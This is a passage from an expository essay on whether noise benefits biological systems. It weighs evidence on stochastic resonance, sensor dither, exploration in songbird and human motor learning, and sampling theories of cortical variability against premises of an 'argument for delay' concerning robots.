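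If added noise helps an animal detect a signal, this implies that its own noise was too weak for that signal, which counts against the idea that animals already have the ideal amount. The variances of independent noises add. If the detector with a threshold of 1 had noise of its own with a spread of 0.3, an experimenter could improve it by adding noise with a spread of 0.61, which would bring the total to the best value of 0.68. If its own noise were already 0.7, any addition would make it worse. For the sense of balance, *Noise and vestibular perception of passive self-motion* gives this as a reason why the best level of added noise differs so much from person to person. If added noise doesn't help, the animal's own noise might be exactly right or far too strong.

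Pantazelou, Dames and colleagues (1995), in *Temperature Dependence and the Role of Internal Noise in Signal Transduction Efficiency*, changed the internal noise of crayfish receptors indirectly, by varying the temperature. The receptors' signal-to-noise ratio rose with internal noise up to a maximum. Differences between animals accustomed to different temperatures disappeared when the researchers plotted the ratio against noise, which suggests that noise mattered more than temperature itself. But temperature affects every chemical process in a cell, so a change in temperature could make a cell both more responsive and noisier. Past the maximum, the internal noise also fell sharply along with the ratio, whereas stochastic resonance predicts that the ratio falls when noise becomes too strong.

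Light has a similar effect. Two light-sensitive nerve cells in the crayfish's abdomen also relay signals about water movement, and illuminating them makes weak movements stand out more clearly. *Stochastic phase synchronization in the crayfish mechanoreceptor/photoreceptor system* reports that researchers have interpreted this as stochastic resonance, with light raising the noise inside the cells. Another possible explanation is that light makes the cells more excitable.

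Sharks provide a stronger candidate. The voltage in some of their sensory cells oscillates just below the threshold for firing, at a rate that depends on water temperature. The oscillation needs noise, which the cell itself generates, to trigger the spikes that carry this rhythm to the brain. However, the evidence comes from recordings of the spikes, not from an experiment that removed the noise.

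Researchers altered the noise reaching a cell in the retina by removing the correlations between its fluctuating inputs while keeping the fluctuations. The cell's signals became less precise. This indicates that correlated noise did less harm than uncorrelated noise, but not that the cell benefited from noise.

*Cardiac Pacemaker Cells Harness Stochastic Resonance to Ensure Fail-Safe Operation* (Okamura, He and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent study to argue that cells use their own noise. The researchers imaged the region of the mouse heart that sets its rhythm and found local calcium signals that were out of step with the beat and about as large as the beat's own signals. They also injected random currents into single pacemaker cells from rabbits. Silent cells began to fire, 21 out of 24 at the weakest current and all of them at the stronger ones. Slow cells became faster and more regular,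 while fast cells became less regular. Very strong noise stopped normal firing. The heart clearly has natural noise and its pacemaker cells can clearly benefit from noise, but the benefit came from noise the researchers injected, and they did not remove the heart's own noise.

Neuroscientists now often use a wider term, stochastic facilitation, for any case in which a neural system achieves some goal better with biologically realistic noise than without it. This includes stochastic resonance and also benefits that involve no input signal, such as noise that keeps a network oscillating at a useful rate. There is also an inverse effect, in which weak noise stops a cell from firing repeatedly. To demonstrate stochastic facilitation, a researcher has to state what the system is for and measure its performance at both normal and reduced noise, a demanding standard that electric noise in a fish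 tank does not meet.

Meeting it would still not prove that the task requires noise. Suppose evolution produced a detector with a high threshold because cells are unavoidably noisy. Removing the noise would harm the animal, just as it would stop the detector whose threshold is 1 from responding, but a detector with a lower threshold could do the same job without noise. Showing that an animal depends on its own noise is therefore not enough to establish premise 2 of the argument for delay, that skilled behaviour could not get the same result without the noise.

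### Many detectors and strong signals

A group of detectors can benefit from noise even when the signal is strong, an effect called suprathreshold stochastic resonance. If 100 detectors all have a threshold of 1 and receive the same signal, then without noise they all fire or none do. Signals of 1.2 and 1.5 both make every detector fire, so the group's output cannot distinguish them.

If each detector has its own independent noise with a spread of 0.5, a signal of 0.8 makes about 34 of them fire, a signal of 1.2 about 66, and a signal of 1.5 about 84. These counts typically vary by 4 or 5, so the count is a rough measure of the signal's strength. If all 100 detectors shared the same noise, they would again fire together or not at all. The correlated noise in higher brain areas would therefore reduce the benefit.

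This benefit also disappears if the detectors' thresholds are better arranged. If they are spaced evenly from 0.02 to 2 and there is no noise, the three signals make 40, 60 and 75 detectors fire every time. Engineers use this arrangement in the flash converter, a chip that compares a voltage with many thresholds at once. McDonnell and Abbott agree that the benefit vanishes in an optimised population, but consider the optimal solution too complicated for real neurons. Identical noisy cells would be simpler and perform nearly as well over a wide range of conditions.

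Researchers have looked hardest for this effect in hearing. Each sound reaches many nerve fibres in parallel, and the hypothesis is that random variation between the fibres lets them carry more detail together than they could without it. McDonnell and Stocks develop the mathematics in *Stochastic Resonance* and leave it to future experiments to establish whether real neurons exploit the effect.

Deafened ears lack several sources of random variation found in healthy ones, so engineers have proposed adding controlled noise to cochlear implants, which stimulate the auditory nerve directly. If this helped users hear better, it would be indirect evidence that healthy hearing relies on noise. The evidence would not be conclusive, because deafness changes much more in the ear than its noise.

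### Dither and better sensors

Engineers deliberately use a close relative of stochastic resonance. A digital sensor rounds each measurement to one of a fixed set of values. If a force sensor in a robot's gripper reports only whole newtons and a cup presses on it with 0.3 newtons, every reading is 0, and so is the average of a thousand readings.

Dither is noise that an engineer adds to a signal before it is rounded. In this example, the sensor rounds to the nearest newton and the true force is 0.3 newtons. If the noise is equally likely to fall anywhere between −0.5 and 0.5 newtons, the sum exceeds 0.5 whenever the noise exceeds 0.2. The sensor therefore reports 1 in about 30% of its readings and 0 in the rest, so the readings average about 0.3. With 100 readings, the typical error of that average is about 0.05 newtons. Audio and image engineers use dither because rounding otherwise produces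 distortion that follows the signal. Dither increases the total noise but breaks up that pattern.

McDonnell and Abbott consider dither an application of stochastic resonance in the broad sense, but quite different from it under the original definition.

A better sensor removes most of the need for dither. With steps of a sixteenth of a newton, a single reading gives 0.3125 newtons, which is usually closer to the true force than the average of 100 dithered readings from the coarse sensor. Amplifying the signal before rounding has the same effect as lowering a threshold, but it reduces the largest force the sensor can register. Once the steps are smaller than the sensor's own electrical noise, that noise provides the dither on its own.

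Oversampling, which means taking more readings than the task requires and averaging them, makes dither more useful. With dither, the errors of separate readings partly cancel, as independent errors do across nerve cells. If the force is steady and there is no noise, the readings are all identical, so averaging them doesn't reduce the error. A robot usually has time for the extra readings. If its policy chooses an action 50 times a second and its sensor takes 10,000 readings a second, it could average 200 readings for each action, which would cut the typical error in the example to about 0.03 newtons.

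The added noise can also be pseudorandom, so a short program can supply it. Premise 3 of the argument for delay, that robots cannot easily replace the noise, is therefore false for detection.

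## Exploration: variability as a way of learning movements

The case for variation being useful is stronger in learning than in detecting signals. Suppose someone reaches for a cup in the dark, and a friend watching through a night-vision camera says only whether the hand touched it. "No" doesn't indicate which way to move, and repeating the same reach would bring the same answer. The person has to try different reaches and keep the ones that work. With the light on, the person could see how far and in which direction the hand had missed, and correct the next reach without trial and error.

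Two kinds of variation affect the reach in the dark. Exploration is deliberate variation of actions in order to find better ones. It need not be conscious, but the nervous system generates it and keeps some record of it. Execution noise is random error between the movement that the person planned and the movement that they made, and the nervous system has no record of it. The direction of the hand on one reach is

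y = x + e + m

where x is the learner's best guess so far, e is the exploration and m is the execution noise. After a success, a simple learner adds e to x. After a failure it leaves x alone.

Suppose the guess is 0° and the hand touches the cup at any angle above 4°. If the learner tries e = 5° without noise, the reach succeeds and the guess moves to 5°. If the learner tries e = −2° and noise adds 7°, the hand also reaches 5° and touches the cup, but the guess moves to −2°, away from the cup. If the learner tries e = 5° and the noise is −3°, the hand stops at 2° and misses the cup, so the learner abandons a change that would have worked.

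### A brain area that varies the song

A young male zebra finch learns to sing by trial and error. He remembers an adult's song, compares his own highly variable sounds with it, and gradually settles on a good copy. Two pathways in his brain control the song. One, the motor pathway, drives the vocal muscles. The other runs through the basal ganglia, deep structures that help animals learn from reward, and ends in an area called LMAN, which sends signals to the motor pathway.

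Ölveczky, Andalman and Fee (2005), in *Vocal Experimentation in the Juvenile Songbird Requires a Basal Ganglia Circuit*, injected a drug into LMAN on both sides of the brain in seven young birds to block spikes there. When the birds sang again, typically 30 to 90 minutes later, their songs were much more regular. In six of the birds, the researchers scored how much each of 25 syllables varied between renditions. The average score fell by 0.2 from 0.46, and every syllable became less variable. The birds also sang their syllables in as regular an order as adults do. The variability returned by the next day.

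Several checks suggest that the effect came from LMAN itself. A second drug, which silences cells but not fibres passing through the area, had a similar effect and wore off sooner, as it normally does. Silencing a neighbouring area did not change syllable variability. Blocking the receptors through which LMAN acts on the motor pathway reduced variability by 0.16, although this also blocked some other signals.

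After the injections, the young birds' song varied less than that of adults singing alone, even though the ion channels, synapses and muscles outside LMAN were presumably as noisy as before. Much of the variation in a young bird's song therefore depends on LMAN, an area the bird can sing without, rather than being an unavoidable result of noise in every cell.

The researchers also recorded from 17 LMAN cells that connect to the motor pathway. Each cell fired differently every time the bird sang the same sequence. The correlation between a cell's spike patterns on different renditions averaged 0.054, compared with 0.90 for cells in the motor pathway of adults. The patterns were almost as irregular as if the spikes had been shifted in time at random, but the difference was statistically significant in 13 of the 17 cells. Ölveczky and colleagues cautioned that LMAN's activity is not completely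 random, and suggested that it might bias the variations towards the song the bird is trying to copy.

Adult birds can also adjust how variable their song is. In *Bidirectional scaling of vocal variability by an avian cortico‐basal ganglia circuit*, Heston, Simon and colleagues (2018) gave cells artificial receptors so that a drug would make them more or less active. Raising activity in LMAN made syllables more variable, and lowering it made them less variable. Changing activity in the basal ganglia part of the circuit had the opposite effects. The LMAN groups had only four and six birds, but the result fits what males do naturally. They sing more regularly to a female than when alone, and their LMAN cells fire fewer bursts when they sing to her.

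It is harder to show that the variation makes learning possible. Young birds with permanent damage to LMAN develop an impoverished song, and adults with such damage fail to change their pitch when experimenters penalise it. But temporarily inactivating LMAN also removes some of the pitch changes that a bird has recently learned. Damage to LMAN therefore takes away the learned correction as well as the variation, and losing either could cause the failure to learn.

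### A learner that tracks only its own variations

Zai, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating the motor exploration in reinforcement learning*, tried to measure how much of a bird's variation is exploration. They analysed 18 adult zebra finches learning to change the pitch of one syllable. A computer recognised the syllable and played a burst of loud hiss whenever its pitch fell on the wrong side of a threshold, which the experimenters moved each night. Over several days, every bird shifted its pitch away from the penalised range.

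Within a single day, however, nine of the 18 birds triggered more penalties in the evening than in the morning. Most birds' pitch drifts downwards during the day and jumps back overnight, and in these nine birds the daily drift worked against the training. A learner that repeated whatever had escaped the penalty would not trigger more penalties as the day went on.

Zai and colleagues explain the pattern by supposing that one part of the brain, which they call a latent learner, learns only from variations it has made itself. The bird's pitch on each rendition is the sum of three parts:

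pitch(t) = e(t) + b(t) + V(t)

The exploration e is a fresh random draw from a bell curve each time. The bias b is what the learner has learned so far. Everything else goes into V, which includes the syllable's stable target pitch, the daily rhythm, a slow drift and the effect of how much the bird has just been singing. The learner updates the bias after every rendition:

b(t) = (1 − δ)b(t−1) + αR(t−1)e(t−1)

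R is −1 after a penalty and 0 otherwise, α is the learning rate, and δ is a leak that pulls the syllable back towards its original pitch. In the birds, α averaged 0.003 and δ averaged 0.0003. If a bird has to raise its pitch and the hiss plays on a rendition where e is −5 Hz, R × e is 5 Hz and the bias rises by 0.015 Hz. If e is 5 Hz and there is no hiss, R is 0 and the bias changes only through the leak. Low variations are penalised more often than high ones, so the bias rises slowly over thousands of renditions, regardless of the daily rhythm.

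The researchers compared this model with a simpler "classical" one that left out the rhythm, the drift and the effect of recent singing, and so treated all variation around the target and the bias as exploration. They fitted both models to each bird and then simulated its pitch. The typical error was 5.8 Hz for the latent learner and 9.1 Hz for the classical model, which also learned too little by the last day.

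That gap overstates the evidence for a learner that ignores everything except exploration, because the classical model could not represent a daily rhythm. A closer competing model included the rhythm and the other influences but learned from them as well as from exploration, and its error was only slightly worse, at 6.3 Hz. Zai and colleagues also adjusted the contents of V by trial and error until the remaining variation looked random. Their finding that exploration resembles independent random draws is therefore partly a result of how they built the model, although simulations with non-random exploration did fail their test.

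Two other results support the distinction more directly. Birds with more estimated exploration improved more each day (correlation 0.50), whereas the amount of other variation was almost unrelated to improvement (0.06). The researchers then damaged LMAN to different extents in 20 birds. The more of LMAN a bird lost, the more its estimated exploration fell (correlation 0.80, compared with 0.54 for total pitch variation). The other variation rose slightly, possibly as a general effect of surgery.

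By this estimate, exploration accounted for an average of 61% of the variation in pitch, and between 41% and 91% in individual birds. These figures may be too high because the model would count random noise in the vocal muscles as exploration. Zai and colleagues assumed that evolution had made such noise small enough to ignore.

### What untraceable noise does to the update

The latent learner's rule makes it possible to calculate what happens if some of the variation is execution noise. Suppose a movement earns a reward of 1 if it goes beyond a threshold at distance d from the learner's current guess, and 0 otherwise. Exploration has a spread of σ and execution noise a spread of τ. The guess moves on average in proportion to the mean of R × e, which is

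σ²/√(σ² + τ²) × φ(d/√(σ² + τ²))

Here φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z, about 0.40 at z = 0 and 0.05 at z = ±2. Zai and colleagues scored a failure as −1 and a success as 0. Subtracting 1 from every reward in this way doesn't change the mean, because exploration averages zero.

With σ = 1, the formula gives these results:

| Distance to reward, d | Execution noise, τ | Chance of success | Average exploration when successful | Mean of R × e |
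|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0 | 2.3% | 2.37 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 1 | 7.9% | 1.32 | 0.10 |

When the threshold is at the current guess (d = 0), half of the attempts succeed with or without noise. But noise makes some changes in the wrong direction succeed and some in the right direction fail, so a success is weaker evidence that the change was a good one, and learning slows by about 30%.

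When the threshold is two spreads away, the learner hardly ever succeeds by exploration alone. Noise sometimes pushes a movement that was already heading the right way over the threshold. The learner gains less from each success because part of the distance came from noise, but it succeeds more than three times as often and learns twice as fast on average.

At d = 2, the mean update rises with execution noise to a peak of about 0.12 at a spread of about 1.7, then falls, as in stochastic resonance. If d is smaller than σ, any noise slows learning. Zai and colleagues suggest that the birds' daily rhythm might similarly bring a syllable close enough to its target for the bird to notice the match and learn from it. They compare this to digging a tunnel at slightly different places until one turns out to have softer soil.

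As with detection, there are better remedies than noise. If the learner explored more widely, with σ = 1.41 and no noise, the total spread would be the same as with σ = 1 and τ = 1, but the mean update would be twice as large, at 0.56 for d = 0 and 0.21 for d = 2. For any given total spread, the update is proportional to the share of the variance that comes from exploration, so replacing noise with variation the learner can trace always makes the update larger.

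The other remedy, which animal trainers call shaping, is to move the threshold closer by first rewarding any reach that is a little better than usual. This brings the update back to 0.40. In simulations of Zai's birds, pitch improved by 4.7 Hz a day when the threshold was at the middle of the previous day's range, and by 3.4 Hz when only the best fifth of the previous day's renditions would have escaped the penalty. In ordinary life nobody adjusts the threshold to suit the learner's current reach, so a learner may face distant thresholds quite often.

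The same arithmetic shows why birds learn slowly. For a syllable at 600 Hz with exploration of 6 Hz (about 1%, as in Zai's birds), the average push is 0.003 × 0.40 × 6, or about 0.007 Hz per rendition. A thousand renditions would raise the pitch by about 6 Hz if the threshold rose with it. The leak would cancel the push once the pitch had risen by about 24 Hz.

### Adding noise to people's reaches

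Therrien, Wolpert and Bastian (2018), in *Increasing Motor Noise Impairs Reinforcement Learning in Healthy Individuals*, tested the effect of untraceable noise directly. Eleven people reached 10 centimetres to a target without seeing their arm, and the target turned green for a success and red for a failure. After the participants had practised, the experimenters shifted the correct direction by 15° without showing the change. A reach then succeeded if it was closer to the new direction than the average of the person's last ten reaches.

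On some days a computer added a random number to the measured angle before deciding whether the reach had succeeded. The noise increased the spread of each person's reaches by either 50% or 150%. People shifted their reaches by about 12° without noise, about 10° with the smaller noise, which was not a significant difference, and about 5° with the larger.

People might have learned less because they received fewer rewards or because some rewards were wrong. With the larger noise, 33.8% of reaches were correctly rewarded, and another 12% were rewarded although the hand was in the wrong place. In a second experiment, ten other people did the task without noise, while the computer withheld enough rewards to keep the rate at 33.8%. They learned as much as when they received every reward. The harm therefore seems to come from rewarding the wrong movements, as when noise carried the reach in the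 example to the cup and the learner's guess moved the other way.

Although the computer's noise did not move anyone's arm, it had some of the effects of real execution noise. Damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps coordinate movement, makes movements less precise. *Effective reinforcement learning following cerebellar damage requires a balance* used a model to attribute patients' poor learning to greater motor noise, and estimated that they explored about as much as healthy people. Therrien and colleagues then compared 12 patients with their own healthy participants. The patients learned about as much in total as healthy people with the larger noise, but more slowly at first. This time, the model estimated that the patients also explored less after failures. The patients were 61 on average and the healthy participants 25, so age may explain some of the difference.

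The threshold in this task followed each person's recent reaches, so it was always close to their current guess. By the calculation above, noise can only do harm there. The experiment is good evidence that noise corrupts learning, but it doesn't test the one condition in which noise might help, when the reward is for movements far from what the learner usually does.

### Whether variable people learn faster

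If variability helps learning, people whose movements vary more should learn faster, and a 2014 study found that they did. Twenty people made quick 20-centimetre reaches along a slightly curved line without seeing the path of their hand. After 250 practice reaches, they began to receive scores from 0 to 1,000 for matching a different, hidden curve. People whose practice reaches had varied more in the direction of the hidden curve tended to learn it faster. The correlation was 0.75, or 0.61 without the most variable person, who was also the fastest learner.

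Learning speed depended on variation in the relevant direction. In a second experiment, 61 people learned one of two hidden curves. People's practice reaches varied more along one curve than the other, and those who had to match that curve learned faster. Their total variability did not explain the difference. In a third experiment, a device pushed 40 people's hands sideways as they moved. They could feel which way they had been pushed and did not need to explore, yet the more variable people still learned faster, with a correlation of 0.46.

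Chen, Mohr and Galea (2017), in *Predicting explorative motor learning using decision-making and motor noise*, found the reverse. In their task, people had 25 attempts to match each of 24 hidden curves and received a score after every attempt. In a separate test, the same people traced visible curves, and the researchers measured motor noise by the spread of their errors. People with more motor noise tended to learn more slowly, with a correlation of −0.47.

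That correlation comes from 20 people, after the researchers excluded four who had hardly tried curved movements. With so few people, it is compatible with a true value between about −0.76 and −0.03. But Chen and colleagues also changed the noise themselves. In one version of the task, people clicked on squares in a grid, so the hand's imprecision did not matter. They scored almost the maximum of 50, compared with 41 in the reaching task. When six new people played the grid game with artificial noise in their scores, matched to the noise in their own movements, their learning curves looked like those for reaching.

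The two results are compatible if the experiments measured different things. Copying a visible curve as accurately as possible gives people no reason to explore, so their errors should consist mostly of execution noise. Unscored practice reaches, made without sight of the hand, allow exploration and slow changes in what a person intends to do. The 2014 measure probably included both exploration and execution noise, and Chen's mostly execution noise, which is the harmful kind.

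*The Statistical Determinants of the Speed of Motor Learning* found no consistent relation between how variable people's movements were and how fast they learned. Eighty of its 90 participants performed one of four tasks, in which the experimenters occasionally displaced the visible result of a movement and measured how much people corrected the next one. Each task had two versions, one of which made people's movements more variable. When people reached towards a target that lay deeper in the workspace, they were more variable and corrected less (7.2% of the displacement against 11.3%). When they reached farther, they were more variable and corrected more (10.0% against 7.1%). In the other two tasks, the correction was about the same in both versions. Pooled data from 132 people in five earlier experiments gave a correlation between variability and learning of −0.058, indistinguishable from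 zero.

The paper uses a standard model of an ideal learner to show why greater variability can accompany either slower or faster learning. If a person's senses are unreliable, movements vary more and the person should give less weight to each error, so learning is slower. If the body or the world changes from moment to moment, movements also vary more, but the person should respond to errors quickly, so learning is faster. The tasks fit this account. People judged the position of the deeper target less precisely by eye, whereas on longer reaches they have a poorer sense of where the hand is and probably rely more on what they see.

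In the model, a positive correlation could also arise without variability helping anyone. A person who overcorrects for every chance error will vary more and also adapt faster to a lasting change. This could explain the result with the device that pushed the hand, but it is less likely to explain the result with the hidden curves, because people had no feedback about their path during practice and so had nothing to overcorrect.

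These null results are compatible with the 2014 findings about hidden curves because the tasks were different. Like the person reaching with the light on, people in the four tasks and the pooled experiments received information about the direction and size of their errors, so they did not need to explore to learn. The null results are still evidence against a general rule that more variable people learn faster.

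A larger comparison comes from children, whose exploration and noise change in opposite directions as they grow. Hill, Tripp and colleagues (2025), in *Age-dependent predictors of effective reinforcement motor learning across childhood*, had 298 children aged 3 to 17 and 87 adults move a cartoon penguin across slippery ice on a screen. In the hardest version, the penguin could cross anywhere, the chance of slipping depended on where it crossed, and one narrow zone was always safe. Children under 9 learned little or nothing about where this zone was, but performance reached adult levels by adolescence.

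Older children varied more after failures and were more precise when aiming at a visible target. In a learning model fitted to each child, exploration after a failure was almost four times as large in the oldest children as in the youngest, and motor noise was about 40% lower. The best of the 31 variants of the model tested included exploration only after failures. In simulations with this variant, the best amount of exploration shrank as motor noise grew, probably because the simulated learner adopts every rewarded change in full. When noise determines many of the outcomes, a reward is weak evidence that the change helped, and large changes would make the learner wander.

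Young children therefore had some reason to explore less, although they generally did not explore by the best amount. Noise was not the main obstacle either. When the game offered seven separate targets, one of which always worked, children aged 3 to 8 learned about as well as adults, even though they were no more precise than in the other versions. The games ran on families' own computers, and the model's "motor noise" includes errors of perception and memory, so the 40% is not a measure of noise in the muscles.

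### Whether exploration has to be random

People's movements vary more after failures than after successes, and researchers usually start from this difference to separate exploration from noise. *Quantifying exploration in reward-based motor learning* examines how to do this experimentally. If exploration stopped completely after a success and were independent of noise, its variance would be the variance after failures minus the variance after successes. Standard deviations of 5° after failures and 3° after successes would then imply exploration with a standard deviation of √(25 − 9) = 4°. This estimate is too low if people still explore a little after a success, as the model of Therrien and colleagues allows.

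Models of this kind also assume that each exploration is an independent random draw. Van der Kooij, Smeets and colleagues (2025), in *The sign of exploration during reward-based motor learning is not independent*, tested this assumption with 61 people who rubbed a pen on a tablet and had to find a hidden force, knowing only whether each attempt succeeded or failed. If people drew forces at random, any three successive forces would be equally likely to come in each of six orders. Both changes go the same way in only two of these orders, rising and falling, so after repeated failures a change should repeat the direction of the previous one a third of the time.

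People repeated the direction 40% of the time when the range of rewarded forces adapted to their recent performance, and 41% of the time when it stayed fixed. The 40% figure is hard to interpret because an adaptive threshold tends to reward changes towards the target, which biases the set of failures that the researchers counted. Models with random exploration could reproduce that figure, but none of the four models tested could reproduce the 41%. People therefore seem to search partly by continuing to press harder or softer for several attempts, although most of the variation is still consistent with random draws. Repeating the direction more often did not clearly make people learn better.

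With the fixed range, reward is also often far from the current movement, and only one of the four models could learn as well as people did. In that model, which came from work on rats, exploration increases after a long time without reward. This amounts to increasing σ when d is large, the better of the two ways of adding variation in the calculation above.

Human voices show a similar mixture. Zai and colleagues asked 14 people to repeat the syllable "da" while a hiss penalised low or high pitches. Their pitch varied in small, random-looking ways, as the birds' did, but they also made 103 sudden jumps of more than 5%, which the birds never made. Half of the jumps followed a recent penalty, compared with the 20% expected by chance, and five of the 14 people jumped more often while the hiss was in use. Some people evidently tried a different pitch on purpose.

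Learning by exploration doesn't require randomness, even in the simplest case. Suppose the threshold is at the learner's current guess, and the learner alternates between changes of +1 and −1. Every +1 succeeds and every −1 fails, so the mean of R × e is 0.5, compared with 0.40 for random changes of the same spread. But if the arm were a little tired on every second reach, the learner could not tell the effect of tiredness from the effect of its own change. It would also never succeed if the reward were at a distance of 2.

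Random draws avoid the first problem because nothing else is likely to vary in step with them. Medical trials assign patients to treatments at random for the same reason. Zai and colleagues use this argument to explain why evolution might favour random exploration. They add that the nervous system becomes more sensitive to errors that repeat in the same direction, so independent variations would not trigger corrections. Both advantages depend on the statistics of the variation, so pseudorandom numbers offer them too. Engineers use pseudorandom numbers to vary a robot's actions in reinforcement learning.

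The source of the variation in LMAN is still unknown. Ölveczky, Zai and their colleagues name candidates ranging from ion channels and synapses to the collective dynamics of a network, but neither team chooses among them. A chaotic network could produce the near-zero correlation between renditions as easily as a random process could, so the correlation doesn't show which is responsible. The variation might also reach LMAN from elsewhere in its circuit.

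Silencing LMAN, damaging it or changing its activity alters the amount of variation in the song, but does not replace one source of variation with another. A decisive experiment would be to silence LMAN, feed a computed pattern with the same statistics into the motor pathway, and see whether the bird still learned. Electrical stimulation of LMAN briefly changes an adult's song, so outside signals can affect it. It would be harder to give the bird a record of the changes. LMAN's fibres branch to both the motor pathway and the basal ganglia, so the learning circuit may normally receive a copy of each variation, which the experimenter would also have to supply.

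Nobody appears to have done this. On the present evidence, premise 2 of the argument for delay holds for learning from reward, but only if it is read as a claim about variability. Animals learn best from variations they can trace, and the experiments give no reason to think those variations have to come from molecular randomness. Noise that the nervous system cannot trace, the kind that muscles and unreliable synapses in the motor pathway would add, slowed learning in most of the conditions researchers have tested.

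## Sampling: whether the brain uses noise to reason about uncertainty

Noise may also have a role in how the brain works out what is in front of it before the hand moves. Someone about to pick up a cup may not be able to see whether it is empty or full of hot coffee, so they have to weigh the possibilities. According to one theory, the brain does this by drawing random samples, and much of the variability that neuroscientists record in the cortex consists of those samples.

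### Why exact reasoning is costly

Bayes' rule gives the correct weight for each possibility. If s is a hypothesis about the world and x is the evidence from the senses,

P(s | x) = P(x | s) × P(s) / Σ P(x | s′) × P(s′)

The top of the fraction is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, multiplied by the prior, which is the hypothesis's probability beforehand. The bottom adds up the same product for every possible hypothesis. The result is the posterior probability. Suppose half the cups on a desk are full and half are empty, and that 35% of empty cups and 15% of full cups look like this one. The products are 0.175 and 0.075, which add up to 0.25, so the cup is empty with probability 0.175/0.25 = 0.7 and full with probability 0.3.

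The sum is easy with two hypotheses, but the number of hypotheses grows very quickly with the number of unknowns. The textbook *Computational Foundations of Cognitive Neuroscience* gives the example of looking for a light switch in a dark bedroom, where the brain has to infer how an edge is tilted at each point of a dim scene. If there are 10 possible tilts and 20 points, there are 10²⁰ combinations to add up. The brain can't treat the points separately, because neighbouring edges tend to line up. Smell has the same difficulty. *Not Noisy, Just Wrong* (Beck, Ma and colleagues, 2012) points out that the time needed to compute the exact answer grows exponentially with the number of odours that matter.

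Sampling-based inference avoids the sum by drawing random examples from the distribution. If 7 of 10 samples are "empty", the estimated probability that the cup is empty is 0.7.

### What a sample is worth

When the true probability is 0.7, the standard error of an estimate from n independent samples is √(0.7 × 0.3 / n). That is about 0.14 with 10 samples and 0.05 with 100, so a rough estimate takes far fewer samples than a precise one.

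Samples are a poor basis for a single guess. If one of two hypotheses has a 70% probability, always choosing it is right 70% of the time, and no number of samples does better. Guessing from one sample is right 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), and going with the majority of 11 samples is right about 67% of the time.

They are more useful when some mistakes are worse than others. Suppose that spilling hot coffee is 10 times as bad as reaching slowly. A fast reach is then 0.3 × 10 = 3 times as bad as a slow one on average, so the person should reach slowly even though the cup is probably empty. Someone who considered only the more likely possibility would reach fast. With 10 samples, at least two are "full" 85% of the time, which is enough to justify slowing down. *The Hamiltonian Brain* gives the example of someone who hears an animal rustling at night. If the chance that it is dangerous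 is below 50%, the best single guess is that it is harmless, but acting on that guess could be fatal.

### A sampler, step by step

Statisticians routinely use Markov chain Monte Carlo to draw samples from a distribution that nobody has computed. In this family of algorithms, each sample is a small random change to the last one. The most common version is the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm.

Suppose the cup is in the dark, at one of five places spaced 1 centimetre apart in a row. The numerator of Bayes' rule gives the places scores of 1, 2, 4, 2 and 1. The algorithm works as follows.

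1. Start with any hypothesis, such as the middle place.
2. Propose the place to its left or right, with equal chance.
3. If the proposed place scores at least as high as the current one, move there. If it scores lower, move with a probability equal to the ratio of the scores. From the middle to its neighbour, that is 2/4, or half the time. If the proposal lies beyond the end of the row, stay.
4. Record the current place, whether or not it has changed, and go back to step 2.

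Over many rounds, the sampler spends 10%, 20%, 40%, 20% and 10% of its time at the five places, matching the correct posterior probabilities. It never adds up the scores, because their sum cancels out of the ratio.

The drawback is that successive samples resemble each other. Each guess is at most 1 centimetre from the previous one, and in this example the correlation between them is 0.75. Between guesses two rounds apart, it is 0.75², or 0.56. As a result, 100 guesses locate the average position about as precisely as 14 independent ones would. A short run also depends on where it started. The textbook uses this to explain anchoring, in which people who see an irrelevant number before estimating Beethoven's birth year give answers too close to that number.

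### Neural activity as samples

In the early 2000s, Hoyer and Hyvärinen proposed in *Interpreting Neural Response Variability as Monte Carlo Sampling of the Posterior* that a cell's changing firing rate is a series of samples. They simulated cells that sampled from a simple model of natural images, 1,000 times for each of 50 image patches. The variance of each cell's response rose with its average, as in real cells, a relation that researchers had taken as a sign of meaningless noise. The simulated values did not match those of real cells, which Hoyer and Hyvärinen attributed partly to their model being much simpler than the visual cortex.

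Their other argument came from ambiguous pictures. The Necker cube is a line drawing that people can see as a cube from either of two angles. Perception jumps between the two, much as a sampler would if the posterior had two peaks. When a change to the picture makes one interpretation more natural, people see it for a larger share of the time. They see only one interpretation at once, which suggests that the samples arrive one after another.

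The theory also predicts that in the dark, a visual cortex that samples should produce patterns like those that ordinary scenes evoke on average, because with no evidence from the eyes the posterior is the same as the prior. *Learning what to expect (in visual perception)* explains this reasoning, which Fiser and colleagues had proposed by 2010. Berkes and colleagues tested the prediction in awake ferrets of different ages in *Spontaneous cortical activity reveals hallmarks of an optimal internal model* (2011). Activity without a stimulus was more similar to evoked activity in older animals, and the match was specific to natural scenes.

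The brain could produce this result without using these patterns as samples. Experience shapes the connections between cells, and those connections influence activity whether or not the animal is looking at a picture. *Stereotyped Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Spontaneous Activity in Visual Cortex* (2025) also found structure in spontaneous activity before the animals' eyes had opened. The same patterns recurred for hours, and some predicted activity up to a second later. In Stringer's mice, movements of the face predicted a good part of the activity that cells shared in the dark. This movement-related activity barely overlapped with the responses to pictures, so it is a poor candidate for samples of possible scenes.

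Orbán, Berkes and colleagues (2016), in *Neural Variability and Sampling-Based Probabilistic Representations in the Visual Cortex*, tested the theory in more detail. Their model treats an image as a mixture of edge-like features, multiplied by an overall contrast. At any moment, the voltages of all the cells represent one guess at the mixture. The researchers set most of the model's parameters from the statistics of natural images and tuned only three to recordings from animals.

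They then compared the model with recordings from cats, monkeys and ferrets. A faint image leaves more uncertainty than a clear one, so the theory predicts more variable responses to it, and the recordings showed this. Rotating a pattern of stripes changes which cells respond most but hardly changes the uncertainty. As predicted, the ratio of the variance of the cells' spike counts to their average stayed the same. Activity without a stimulus was closer to the average response to natural films than to the response to stripes or random blocks. Festa, Aschner and colleagues (2021), in *Neuronal variability reflects probabilistic inference tuned to natural image statistics*, later combined image statistics with recordings from macaques, and their results also favoured sampling.

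These comparisons show that variability changes as a sampler's would, but not that the rest of the brain uses it as a measure of uncertainty. Nobody appears to have altered the variability alone to see whether an animal's confidence changed.

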